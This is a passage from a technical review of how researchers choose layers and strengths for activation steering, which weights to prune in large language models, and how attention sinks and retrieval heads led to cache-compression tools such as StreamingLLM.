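Hundia and colleagues then tried to predict success on single examples, expecting a steered answer to show the behaviour if its activation had a positive $\kappa$. They measured agreement with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for chance. On multiple-choice questions, the coefficient was between 0.92 and 1.00 for three behaviours whose highest $d'$ was about 5 to 10. It was between −0.07 and 0.30 for sycophancy and survival instinct, whose highest $d'$ was about 1.7 to 2.5. In full answers,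 the prediction was inconsistent for every way of building the vector. A user could therefore choose a layer by geometry but would still have to read the answers to find out whether the steering had worked.

The rule was worst at choosing layers for hallucination, which is one of the predictable cases. Clean separation at a layer evidently lets a researcher detect the behaviour there, but another layer may still be better for changing it. Hase and colleagues had found the same mismatch in editing.

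### A theory with the opposite ranking

Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TOPOSTEER*, argue that separability is the wrong quantity for choosing a layer. Their method's main competitor is LayerNavigator (Hao Sun and colleagues, 2025), which scores each layer by the sum $D + C$. The term $D$ measures separability as the share of variation along the steering vector that comes from the difference between the positive and negative groups. The term $C$ measures consistency as the average cosine between the steering vector and each pair's displacement (the positive activation minus the negative one).

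The first term is closely related to $d'$. In the units used above, the averages lie at ±1 and the examples vary around them with variance $s^2 = 4/d'^2$, so

$$D = \frac{1}{1 + s^2} = \frac{d'^2}{d'^2 + 4}.$$

$D$ rises whenever $d'$ rises, so ranking layers by $D$ is the same as ranking them by $d'$, apart from a rescaling step that LayerNavigator first applies to the activations. Nguyen and colleagues' tests of $D$ alone are therefore close to an independent test of Hundia and colleagues' rule.

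TopoSteer uses only the displacements. It treats each one as a point, connects the points with the shortest network of straight lines between them (a minimum spanning tree), and uses the total length as the layer's score. In the example, the displacements are (2, 0) and (6, 0) at layer A, and (−2, 0) and (10, 0) at layer B. With only two points, the tree is a single line, of length 4 at layer A and 12 at layer B. TopoSteer rescales these lengths to 1.8 and 3.3, so it ranks layer B higher. LayerNavigator gives layer A a score of 0.8 + 1 = 1.8 and layer B a score of 0.31 + 0 = 0.31.

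Nguyen and colleagues prove that this reversal is general. If the two averages stay fixed and the variation between examples grows by a factor $\sigma$, the tree's length grows in proportion to $\sigma$ while separability falls as $B/(B + \sigma^2 W)$, where $B$ and $W$ are the variation between and within the groups. This proves that the two scores can disagree, but not that the longer tree marks the better layer. The informal argument for TopoSteer even seems to favor a shorter tree. It starts from the observation that steering replaces many displacements with their average, which should work best where the displacements are similar, and a long tree means that they differ. Nguyen and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the disagreement comes from the rescaling, which shortens the tree at layers where the groups are far apart.

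The experiments covered six behaviours, five models from 3 to 32 billion parameters, and budgets of one, two or three steered layers. Performance is the average probability of the answer that matches the behaviour. The results below are averages of the published results over all 15 combinations of model and budget.

| Rule for choosing layers | Average probability | Beat random layers |
|---|---|---|
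| No steering | 75.3% | – |
| Separability alone ($D$) | 77.1% | 5 of 15 |
| Random layers from the middle third | 77.5% | – |
| LayerNavigator ($D + C$) | 78.8% | 13 of 15 |
| TopoSteer | 78.9% | 12 of 15 |
| TopoSteer, displacements scaled to equal length | 81.5% | 13 of 15 |

The paper reports that TopoSteer beat LayerNavigator in 10 of 15 comparisons and tied one, but this result is for the version with equal lengths. The main version won seven, lost seven and tied one. Most of the equal-length version's lead comes from a single model, Qwen2.5-3B, and its average on the other four is slightly below the main version's. Choosing layers by separability alone did worse than choosing them at random in 10 of 15 comparisons, though some of the margins were tiny. When the team added layers one at a time and recomputed the vectors after each step, random layers beat every rule in one case, Qwen2.5-7B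 with three layers.

Nguyen and colleagues also compared the main version of TopoSteer with W2S-Multi, a search-based method that tries steering at every layer on 200 labelled prompts per task and trains a small network to choose layers for each new prompt. W2S-Multi averaged 81.3%, against 78.9% for TopoSteer, but took 15.9 minutes for all six tasks instead of 8.4. W2S-Multi would have beaten the equal-length version of TopoSteer on four of the five models and trailed it by almost eight points on Qwen2.5-3B. TopoSteer's saving of seven and a half minutes is modest, though it would grow with the number of tasks.

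In an appendix, the team searched over many other topological scores, distance measures and numbers of layers. The best combination for each model and behaviour matched or beat LayerNavigator in 29 of 30 cases, but no single combination was best in every case. The researchers rightly call this an upper bound, because they picked each combination after seeing the results. Choosing among theoretical scores in this way is another empirical sweep.

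### Why the two papers can both be right

Hundia and colleagues found that choosing layers by separability recovers most of what a sweep can gain, and Nguyen and colleagues found that it often does worse than choosing them at random. The results are compatible because the two teams used different baselines. If most middle layers steer about equally well, almost any choice among them, even a random one, will recover 80% of the possible gain. Hundia and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include random layers, so it doesn't show how much of the 83% is due to $d'$. Their sweep also left out the early and late layers that steer poorly.

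The two studies also set steering strength differently. Hundia and colleagues tried five strengths at each layer and kept the best, while Nguyen and colleagues used a strength of 1 everywhere. Steering vectors vary in length from layer to layer, so a strength of 1 can be too weak at one layer and too strong at another. If a rule picks a layer that would work best at strength 3, its score reflects that layer's best performance under the first protocol but not under the second.

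But tuning wouldn't explain every case, since 1 was also the lowest strength Hundia and colleagues tried. On Qwen2.5-3B, choosing layers by separability did worse than no steering at all, and the steering seems more likely to have been too strong than too weak. For conscientiousness, steering at the three most separable layers lowered the probability of the matching answer from 69% to 51%, about chance. Perplexity, a measure of how unnatural the model's text is, doubled from 5.1 to 10.1.

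That example also shows that "top three" means different things in the two papers. Hundia and colleagues tested three layers separately and used the best one, whereas Nguyen and colleagues steered at all three together. Highly separable layers tend to be neighbours, in this case layers 21 to 23, so Nguyen and colleagues applied nearly the same push three times in a row. Part of the 97% comes from using validation data to choose one layer out of three, which Nguyen and colleagues' methods did not do.

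The negative result also has limits. The random layers were drawn with a fixed random seed from the middle third of each model, which is itself a good rule of thumb from past experiments. Without Qwen2.5-3B, separability was slightly ahead of random layers on average, at 81.6% against 81.2%. The obvious next experiment is to give random layers the same 5 or 15 runs as the layers with the highest $d'$ and tune the strength for both. Until someone does this, $d'$ is a quick way to make a shortlist, with weak evidence that it is better than picking three middle layers at random.

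### How far to push

Steering at any layer requires choosing a strength $\alpha$. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives what should happen as $\alpha$ increases in a much simplified model. The model has one vector for each context and has learned the training probabilities perfectly. Each concept is a separate set of words, and each context contains only one concept.

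Under these assumptions, a difference-in-means vector multiplies the probability of each word $z$ by an exponential factor:

$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z')\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}.$$

$M(z)$ is the average log-probability of the word after texts that express the concept, minus its average after texts that don't. The rate of change is

$$\frac{dp_\alpha(z)}{d\alpha} = p_\alpha(z)\,\bigl(M(z) - \bar{M}_\alpha\bigr),$$

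where $\bar{M}_\alpha$ is the average of $M$ over all words, weighted by their current probabilities. A word becomes more likely as long as its $M$ is above this average. But the average itself rises with $\alpha$ as words with high $M$ take over, so it eventually overtakes every word except those with the highest $M$. Suppose a model can say only three words while someone steers it towards joy.

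| Word | $M$ | $\alpha = 0$ | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 2$ | $\alpha = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ecstatic" | 2 | 10% | 37% | 71% | 90% |
| "happy" | 1 | 20% | 27% | 19% | 9% |
| "table" | 0 | 70% | 35% | 9% | 2% |

As steering toward joy gets stronger, the probability of "happy" rises and then falls, even though the word fits the concept. This explains why moderate steering produces fluent text about a concept, while strong steering tends to repeat a few words. The probability of the concept as a whole keeps rising along an S-shaped curve.

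The theory also predicts that at small steering strengths, the model's average prediction error on ordinary text rises in proportion to $\alpha^2$, so doubling a small strength quadruples the damage. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that in real transformers the damage levels off at very high strengths, because the network rescales its activations before producing words. Once the steering vector dominates those activations, the output no longer depends on the prompt.

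These predictions mostly held in tests on 11 language models and 12 concepts. Most of the tracked words rose and then fell in probability, and the error curves had the predicted shape. The probability of the concept mostly followed an S-shape, except in some cases where strong steering made the model produce punctuation. This is good agreement for such a simple theory, but the theory predicts the shape of the curves, not the best value of $\alpha$. The peaks also move from prompt to prompt, and the simplified model has no layers, so it can't be used to choose one.

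The researchers therefore recommend a two-step search. The user first finds the strength at which the output visibly degenerates, then looks below that point for the strength that has the largest effect while keeping quality within a set limit. The range and the reason for the limit come from theory, but the user finds the strength itself by trial and error.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, ran a similar search for seven behaviours in four models. He scanned every layer at strengths of 1 and −1, then tried eight strengths at the nine layers around the best one. For a model with 32 layers, this takes at most 136 runs, compared with 256 for the full grid, so theory is not the only way to reduce the number of runs. He then chose the strength with the largest effect among those that kept losses on three general benchmarks within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points.

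The effects on behaviour carried over well to new data, with a rank correlation of 0.945 between validation and test. The limits on damage held up less well. With a limit of one point, only 37.5% of the chosen settings passed both the behaviour and benchmark tests on new data, compared with 72.7% at three points and 76.8% at five. Raj also found that the angle between two steering vectors only modestly predicts how much steering one behaviour changes another, so developers still have to measure side effects.

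## Choosing which weights to remove

Researchers can test every layer of a model because there are only a few dozen, but they can't delete each of its billions of weights in turn and measure the harm. Theory is more useful for choosing weights because a formula can estimate the harm without that search. Engineers also prune attention heads and stored tokens, but the theory is oldest and most exact for single weights.

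### Curvature and the cost of a weight

The simplest rule is to remove the weights closest to zero. At the end of the 1980s, Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, derived a better rule from the network's training error $E$. If each weight $w_i$ changes by a small amount $\delta w_i$, the error changes by

$$\delta E = \sum_i g_i\,\delta w_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i h_{ii}\,\delta w_i^2 + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \neq j} h_{ij}\,\delta w_i\,\delta w_j + \dots$$

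Here $g_i$ is the slope of the error with respect to weight $i$, and the $h_{ij}$ are the error's second derivatives, which form the Hessian matrix $H$. The diagonal entry $h_{ii}$ is the curvature, or how sharply the error bends when only weight $i$ changes.

Three assumptions simplify this expression. If training has reached a minimum, the slopes are zero. If the changes are small enough, the higher-order terms are negligible. If the weights don't interact, the terms with $i \neq j$ also vanish. Deleting weight $k$ means setting $\delta w_k = -w_k$, so the estimated harm is

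$$s_k = \frac{h_{kk}\,w_k^2}{2}.$$

A small weight can therefore matter more than a large one if the error is more sensitive to it.

Le Cun and colleagues tested the score on a network with 2,578 adjustable parameters that reads handwritten digits. Deleting parameters by this score raised the error much less than deleting the smallest ones, and random deletion raised it too much to fit on the same chart. The sum of the scores also predicted the measured error well until about 800 parameters, or 30% of the total, were gone, after which the terms the theory neglects became important.

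A few years later, Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, dropped the assumption that weights don't interact, because the interactions were large in every problem they examined. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, also adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the one it deletes. To delete weight $q$, it looks for the change $\delta w$ that minimises $\frac{1}{2}\delta w^\top H\,\delta w$ while setting $w_q$ to zero. Let $e_q$ be a vector with 1 in position $q$ and 0 elsewhere. With a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint, the minimum satisfies $H\,\delta w = -\lambda e_q$, and requiring $\delta w_q = -w_q$ gives $\lambda = w_q/[H^{-1}]_{qq}$. The correction and the resulting rise in error are then

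$$\delta w = -\frac{w_q}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}}\,H^{-1}e_q, \qquad L_q = \frac{w_q^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq}}.$$

If $H$ is diagonal, $L_q$ reduces to the Optimal Brain Damage score. If all the curvatures are also equal, it ranks weights by magnitude. So even ranking by magnitude, the simplest rule, rests on a rather implausible hypothesis about the network.

Hassibi and Stork compared magnitude pruning, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon on a nine-weight network that had learned XOR, where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Each rule removed a different weight. The networks pruned by the first two rules could not relearn the task even with more training, while the one pruned by Optimal Brain Surgeon made no errors and needed no retraining. On three larger benchmarks, Optimal Brain Surgeon cut networks of 58, 39 and 39 weights to 14, 15 and 4 with the same accuracy.

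### SparseGPT and the 175-billion-parameter problem

The Hessian of a network with $n$ weights has $n^2$ entries, which is hopeless for a large language model. Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, made the calculation manageable by changing what it tries to preserve. Instead of the model's overall error, they work on one layer at a time and try to keep its output the same on some sample text:

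$$\min_{M,\,\hat{W}} \|WX - (M \odot \hat{W})X\|^2.$$

$W$ is the layer's weight matrix, $X$ is the layer's inputs, $\hat{W}$ is the adjusted weights, and $M$ is a mask with 1 for each weight kept and 0 for each removed. This objective is quadratic, so the Optimal Brain Surgeon formulas are exact for each deletion in a row of $W$, with $XX^\top$ as the Hessian.

Because each row loses a different set of weights, each would need its own matrix inverse, and the work would grow with the fourth power of the layer's width. SparseGPT avoids this by going through the columns in the same order for every row and adjusting only the weights it hasn't reached yet. All rows can then share one sequence of inverses, so the work grows with the third power. The disadvantage is that fewer weights can be adjusted to compensate for each one removed.

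Frantar and Alistarh used this method to remove half the weights of OPT-175B, a 175-billion-parameter model, with little loss of accuracy. This took under 4.5 hours on a single graphics processor. Magnitude pruning preserved the model's accuracy only until 10% of the weights were removed, and its accuracy collapsed beyond 30%.

### Wanda and the very large activations

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, arrived at a simpler score from an observation about language models. Tim Dettmers and colleagues had found that in models above roughly 6 billion parameters, a few dimensions of the activations hold values about 100 times larger than usual, and that zeroing them badly damages the model. A small weight that multiplies one of these values may matter more than a large weight elsewhere. Sun and colleagues' method, Wanda, therefore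 scores the weight from input $j$ to output $i$ as

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \|X_j\|_2,$$

where the norm $\|X_j\|_2$ is the square root of the summed squares of input $j$ over the sample tokens.

The classical theory gives the same ranking as Wanda. Deleting only $W_{ij}$ changes the output by $W_{ij}x_j$ at each token, so the squared error over all tokens is $W_{ij}^2\|X_j\|_2^2$, the square of Wanda's score. Optimal Brain Damage gives the same expression when applied to SparseGPT's layer objective, whose second derivative with respect to $W_{ij}$ is $2\|X_j\|_2^2$. Sun and colleagues also derive this expression from SparseGPT's own score, $W_{ij}^2/[(XX^\top)^{-1}]_{jj}$, by keeping only the diagonal of $XX^\top$.

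Suppose an output has four inputs and must lose two of its weights.

| Input | Weight | Input norm | Wanda's score | Magnitude removes | Wanda removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | no | yes |
| 2 | −0.6 | 2 | 1.2 | no | no |
| 3 | 0.3 | 10 | 3.0 | yes | no |
| 4 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 | yes | yes |

If the inputs are uncorrelated, magnitude pruning causes a squared error of 3.0² + 0.3² = 9.09, and Wanda causes 0.8² + 0.3² = 0.73.

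Wanda ignores interactions between inputs, so it can miss corrections that are possible when inputs are correlated. Suppose input 1 is $x$ and input 2 is always $2x$. The first two weights contribute $0.8x - 0.6(2x) = -0.4x$. Deleting the first weight and changing the second from −0.6 to −0.2 would leave the output unchanged. Wanda deletes the first weight without adjusting the second, so the output changes by $0.8x$.

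### How the rules did on LLaMA

Sun and colleagues compared the methods on Meta's LLaMA models using perplexity. A perplexity of 7 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. The researchers removed half the weights, either without a fixed pattern or in a 2:4 pattern, where two of every four neighbouring weights must be zero. Some Nvidia chips can use the 2:4 pattern to run models faster, and LLaMA-7B ran 1.24 times as fast with it.

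| Method | 7B, free choice | 7B, 2:4 pattern | 30B, 2:4 pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 5.68 | 5.68 | 4.77 |
| Magnitude | 17.29 | 42.13 | 9.10 |
| Wanda | 7.26 | 11.53 | 6.90 |
| SparseGPT | 7.22 | 11.00 | 7.16 |

When free to remove any weights, Wanda achieved nearly all of SparseGPT's improvement over magnitude pruning. It computed its scores for the 7B model in half a second, while SparseGPT took 203 seconds. When a fixed sparsity pattern forced the removal of useful weights, SparseGPT's corrections helped the 7B model but not the 30B model. Corrections also matter more when more weights are removed. At 70% sparsity, adding them to Wanda lowered perplexity from 84.50 to 29.65, though neither result is good enough for practical use.

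The local theory only partly explains Wanda's success, which also came from trial and error. A layer's total error is a sum over all its outputs, so the theory implies deleting the lowest-scoring weights anywhere in the layer, which gave a perplexity of 7.95. Sun and colleagues got 7.26 by removing half the weights of each output separately. They justify this choice by experiment, and it did not help with image classifiers. SparseGPT's more exact score, used with the same grouping and without corrections, gave 7.41, so a better approximation of the layer's error did not yield a better model. This may be because input norms are easier to estimate from a small sample than a full inverse matrix.

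Magnitude pruning improved even more when Sun and colleagues compared each weight only with others applied to the same input, which lowered perplexity from 17.29 to 8.86. The input norm is the same for every weight in such a group, so magnitude pruning and Wanda would remove the same weights from it. The new grouping achieves 84% of Wanda's improvement, which suggests that most of the damage from magnitude pruning comes from removing too many weights from a few important inputs.

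### The shuffling tests

A derived score can thus work for a coarser reason than its derivation implies. In 2020, two teams found a more extreme case in methods that prune an image classifier before training it. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues examined three such methods in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (2020), each with a score derived from a hypothesis about what a network needs in order to learn. SNIP multiplies each weight by its gradient to estimate the weight's effect on the error. GraSP is designed to preserve the flow of gradients through the network, and SynFlow scores the paths that run through each weight.

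In one study, researchers kept the number of weights each pruning method removed from each layer but chose at random which ones to remove. After training, the networks were as accurate as those pruned by the original methods, and some were better. Giving the surviving weights new random starting values didn't reduce accuracy either. The researchers also reversed GraSP's ranking, removing the weights it rated most important, and accuracy stayed the same. The methods' scores were useful only for deciding how much to prune each layer.

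Su, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, also found that SNIP and GraSP worked just as well when the data for the pruning step had random labels and scrambled pixels. They then set a simple proportion of weights to remove from each layer and chose those weights at random. A standard image classifier pruned this way, with 90% of its weights removed, reached 93.77% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.65% for SNIP, 93.01% for GraSP and 93.70% for the unpruned network.

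These results apply to untrained networks. Shuffling does hurt magnitude pruning after training, and when Frankle and colleagues applied SNIP and SynFlow later in training, both became more accurate and more sensitive to shuffling. Individual weights can also matter before training. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) describes an optimiser that searches for a good mask. Even in a version that prunes before training, its masks lost accuracy when shuffled, so the search captured differences between individual weights that the derived scores had missed.

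Wanda and magnitude pruning both removed half of every layer in LLaMA, so layer proportions can't explain Wanda's advantage. The choice of weights within the layers must matter. High accuracy alone would not have shown this, just as GraSP's accuracy did not show that its ranking was irrelevant. To learn why a derived score works, researchers have to destroy the information that should matter according to the theory and see whether performance falls.

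### Evolving a formula

Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Pruner-Zero*, searched for a pruning score instead of deriving one. Their program represents a formula as a tree built from weights, activations, gradients and operations such as multiplication and square root. It began with 50 formulas and ran for 300 iterations. In each, it took two parents from among the ten best candidates in a random sample, swapped branches between them and sometimes changed an operation. It then used the new formula to remove half the weights of LLaMA-2-7B, measured perplexity on the WikiText2 dataset, and discarded the worst formula in the population. A test took less than five minutes, so the whole search needed at most about 30 hours. The winner was

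$$S = |W| \times |W| \times \sigma(|G|),$$

where $G$ is the gradient and $\sigma$ rescales its values to between 0 and 1.

The formula closely resembles Optimal Brain Damage. Both multiply the squared weight by a measure of sensitivity, but the formula uses the size of the gradient instead of the curvature. The two quantities are related, and Hassibi and Stork had estimated their Hessian from gradients of the network's outputs. The resemblance is only modest evidence for the theory, because Dong and colleagues took the ingredients and operations from existing formulas.

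In the paper's tests, the formula transferred well. Its perplexity on LLaMA-7B was 6.95, compared with 7.26 for Wanda. It also beat Wanda on larger LLaMA models and on the older OPT family, though by only 0.08 on OPT-6.7B. With magnitude pruning as the baseline (perplexity 17.29), Wanda's recovered share on LLaMA-7B is (17.29 − 7.26)/(17.29 − 6.95) = 0.97. SparseGPT still beat the formula in some cases, including the 2:4 pattern on LLaMA-2-7B.

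But the comparison gave the evolved formula an advantage, because Dong and colleagues used WikiText2 to guide the search, collect the gradients and measure the final results, whereas Wanda's inputs came from C4, a collection of web text. They also report that LLaMA-2-70B scored 71.1% on seven question-answering tasks with half its weights removed, four points more than the unpruned model. Such a large improvement is hard to believe, since Wanda and SparseGPT left the model's score almost unchanged.

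Liu, He and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in *OPTISHEAR*, using C4 samples for every method. Pruner-Zero then had higher perplexity than Wanda on seven of eight models, including LLaMA-7B (7.13 against 6.90) and LLaMA-2-7B, the model used in the search (6.86 against 6.47). On question-answering tasks, each method won on four models, and Pruner-Zero's wins were all on the newer LLaMA-3 and Mistral models. Liu and colleagues were proposing a rival to both methods, so they had no obvious reason to favour Wanda. Much of Pruner-Zero's original lead probably came from the choice of text.

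### A new formula for each model

Liu and colleagues argue that no fixed formula suits every model, because weights and activations are distributed differently in LLaMA-3 than in its predecessors. Their program, OptiShear, searches for a formula of the form

$$S_{ij} = \alpha F_1(|W_{ij}|) \cdot \beta F_2(\|X_j\|_2),$$

with seven options for each of $\alpha$, $\beta$, $F_1$ and $F_2$, or about 2,400 combinations. It tries 350 of them and scores each by how much pruning changes the output of the model's final layer, which is faster than measuring perplexity. A search takes between one and two and a half hours on one graphics processor.

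OptiShear's search reached a perplexity of 6.78 on LLaMA-7B, compared with 6.90 for Wanda. The gap was larger on LLaMA-3-8B, where OptiShear scored 9.23 and Wanda scored 10.57. The unpruned LLaMA-3-8B scored 5.80, so OptiShear's increase in perplexity was 28% smaller than Wanda's.

The published list of winning formulas raises doubts about these margins. For LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-2-7B, the search returned the formula of RIA, a hand-designed refinement of Wanda. For the chat versions of LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, the listed formulas are Wanda's score with constant factors and, in one case, a square root. Neither change can alter the ranking of weights, so these formulas should remove the same weights as Wanda. Yet the reported perplexity on the LLaMA-3 chat model is 11.37 for OptiShear and 16.37 for Wanda. Either the list contains errors or something besides the formula differed between the runs.

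The formulas also transferred only between similar models. One found on LLaMA-2 worked on LLaMA-1, and one found on LLaMA-3 worked on Mistral, but formulas from LLaMA-3 failed on LLaMA-1 and LLaMA-2. Wanda needs no new search for each model, although it performed worse on LLaMA-3 than in its earlier results.

OptiShear's second search looks more useful. It keeps the formula fixed and searches for how much to prune from each layer, allowing slightly more or less than the overall target. With these proportions, Wanda's perplexity fell from 6.90 to 6.72 on LLaMA-7B and from 10.57 to 9.45 on LLaMA-3-8B. This is a hybrid in which a derived score ranks the weights within each layer and search sets how many to remove. This makes sense because a theory about one layer's output doesn't show how to divide the pruning among layers.

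### An AI agent in charge of pruning

Kodathala and Vunnam (2026), in *LLMs can Compress LLMs*, let an AI agent choose which layers to prune. In each round, their program calculates Wanda scores and gradient sizes for all layers of a Qwen3 model and passes a summary to the agent, Gemini 3 Flash. The agent selects layers to prune further and sets the amount for each, and Wanda scores determine which of their weights to delete. The program then reports the change in perplexity to the agent. If perplexity rose by more than 15%, the program also restores the previous version of the model and instructs the agent to be more cautious. It rolled back 2 of 21 rounds on the 8B model and 4 of 40 on the 4B model.

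| Qwen3-8B, about 43% sparsity | General knowledge test (MMLU) | Factual questions (FreebaseQA) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 77.4% | 50.6% | 9.72 |
| Magnitude, 4:8 pattern | 36.3% | 1.3% | 60.67 |
| Agent | 56.7% | 25.2% | 19.06 |

The agent's lead is large, but the baselines were weak. Kodathala and Vunnam compared it only with magnitude pruning in fixed patterns, so the agent had both a better score for ranking weights and a free choice of which to remove. In Sun and colleagues' results for LLaMA-7B, switching from magnitude pruning in a 4:8 pattern to ordinary Wanda cut the rise in perplexity by a factor of seven. The agent cut it by a factor of five and a half on Qwen3-8B. The models differ, but Wanda alone could plausibly account for the whole improvement. The agent still needs to be compared with Wanda removing the same share of weights from every layer. A simple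 optimiser choosing the shares would be a useful second baseline.

The leading methods in 2026 still build on the scores from 2023. Kodathala and Vunnam describe Wanda++, a 2025 extension of Wanda that adds gradients from each block of the model. It lowers perplexity by up to 32% relative to Wanda and prunes a 7B model in under ten minutes. Neither they nor Liu and colleagues compared their own methods with Wanda++, so there is no clear leader. The best-supported combination is a Wanda-like score, a search for the proportion of weights to remove from each layer, and SparseGPT's corrections where a strict pattern or high sparsity makes them worthwhile.

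Pruning a large model isn't always better than using a smaller unpruned one. In Sun and colleagues' tests, LLaMA-65B with half its weights removed, in no fixed pattern, scored 66.7% on seven tasks, slightly above the unpruned 30B model's 65.4%. When the weights were removed in hardware-friendly patterns, the smaller unpruned model was generally better. Pruning can also cause serious losses that don't show up in perplexity. Kodathala and Vunnam cite a benchmark on which every pruning method lost performance on knowledge-intensive tasks with only 25–30% of the weights removed, even when perplexity had barely changed. The model pruned by their own agent lost half its accuracy on factual questions. The derived scores preserve a layer's output and most of the searches optimise perplexity or a similar measure, so both approaches may be selecting weights by the wrong criterion.

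## Attention sinks and retrieval heads as sources of tools

Pruning a model's weights shrinks it once, but a language model also uses more memory as it reads. For every token, each attention head stores two vectors, a key and a value. When a new token arrives, the head scores each earlier token by how well its key fits the new one. It turns the scores $s_j$ into softmax weights and outputs the weighted average of the values $v_j$:

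$$w_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j w_j v_j.$$

The KV cache, which stores keys and values, grows with every token. *DuoAttention* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2024) puts its size at 137 GB or more for Llama-3-8B with a million tokens, while a single high-end graphics card held 80 GB.

Keeping only the most recent tokens in the cache saves memory, but the model's output collapses soon after the first token is dropped. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, had Llama-2-13B read a 65,000-token book with a cache of 1,024 tokens. Perplexity was 5,158 when the cache held the latest 1,024 tokens, but 5.40 when it held the first four and the latest 1,020.

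### Why the first tokens matter

Xiao and colleagues found that in Llama-2-7B, heads beyond the first two layers concentrated heavily on the first token, whatever it was. They call the first tokens attention sinks and explain them by the softmax formula, which forces a head's attention weights to add up to 1. A head that finds no relevant token must still put its weight somewhere, and training can settle on the first tokens because every later token can attend to them.

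A head with four stored tokens shows why deleting a sink does damage. Each token's value is a single number, and the sink's value is zero.

| Token | Score | Value | Weight with the sink | Weight without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token (sink) | 5 | 0 | 96.9% | – |
| Second | 1 | 4 | 1.8% | 57.6% |
| Third | 0 | 2 | 0.7% | 21.2% |
| Fourth | 0 | 2 | 0.7% | 21.2% |
| **Output** | | | **0.10** | **3.15** |

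The head contributed almost nothing before the sink was deleted, but afterward it adds a large, meaningless output to the residual stream. If the sink held a share $a$ of the attention weight, deleting it multiplies every other weight by $1/(1-a)$, which is about 32 here. When this happens in many heads at once, later layers receive inputs unlike anything in training.

The opening tokens matter much more for their position than for their meaning. When the team replaced the first four with line breaks, perplexity was 5.60, nearly as good as with the original words.

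### StreamingLLM

The resulting tool, StreamingLLM, needs no training. It keeps a few initial tokens and a window of recent ones, and renumbers their positions consecutively. The hypothesis implies that some initial tokens must stay but does not determine how many, so the team tried five settings.

| Perplexity by number of initial tokens kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 10.51 | 9.59 | 9.54 |
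| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 15.00 | 14.99 | 14.98 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 | 12.09 | 12.02 |
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 |

"Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks" settled on keeping four initial tokens in the cache, although one was enough for three of the models it tested. The damage from keeping none varied enormously between models, and Falcon and Pythia got worse but did not collapse.

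With four sinks, StreamingLLM kept the models stable over 4 million tokens. The only other method with acceptable quality recomputed the keys and values of the whole window for each new token. StreamingLLM had almost the same perplexity as this method and was up to 22.2 times faster per token, though this figure doesn't measure its speed against ordinary use of a full cache.

StreamingLLM doesn't extend the model's memory, because text that leaves the window is lost. Xiao and colleagues' question-answering test always placed the answer 20 lines back. StreamingLLM does poorly on tasks that need older text. In Xiao, Tang and colleagues' tests, Llama-3-70B solved 47.85% of programming problems with the full cache, but only 5.57% when using StreamingLLM with half the cache.

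It is unclear how much credit the hypothesis deserves, because a reader can't tell whether the recovery or its explanation came first. The paper's abstract presents the recovery as an observation that the team then explained, while its introduction derives the method from the explanation. The team also didn't compare StreamingLLM with an automated search over which tokens to keep. A sweep that included the first few tokens would have found the same fix in a handful of runs, but without the attention maps there was little reason to include them.

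The team then tested a prediction of the hypothesis. If models use several initial tokens because training gives them no consistent first token, a model trained with a dedicated sink token should need only that one. The team trained small models of 160 million parameters, and the prediction held. The model with a dedicated token reached a perplexity of 18.01 using that token alone. The ordinary model reached 18.49 with one initial token and needed two to reach 18.05.

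A second remedy follows even more directly from the explanation. Evan Miller had proposed adding 1 to the softmax denominator so that the weights no longer have to sum to 1. A model trained this way scored 19.90 with one initial token, worse than the ordinary model, and still needed four initial tokens to reach 18.01. Removing the constraint on the sum was therefore not enough by itself, at least at this scale.

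StreamingLLM is among the clearest cases of a mechanism that became a working tool. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) still describes its recipe of four initial tokens plus a recent window as the solution to the collapse.

StreamingLLM also rests on a coarse theory. It uses only the sink's location, so it works without an explanation of how the sink forms. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sink in that model to three interacting components and notes that other models form sinks without one or another of them.

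### Retrieval heads

If some heads attend mostly to sinks and recent tokens, others must retrieve facts from far back in the text. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) searched for these heads after hypothesising that a large model might contain heads specialised in copying the relevant part of a long text. They based this hypothesis on earlier work on induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, and CopyNet, an older network that copied words from input to output.

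Their test hides a sentence, the needle, in a long unrelated text and asks about it. A head counts as copying a token if the model is writing that token and the head puts its largest weight on the same token inside the needle. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ the set that head $h$ copies, then

$$\text{retrieval score} = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}.$$

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Over about 600 tests per model, only 3% to 6% of heads averaged above 0.1. Finetuned models used largely the same heads as the models they came from, with correlations above 0.8 between the heads' scores in the two models.

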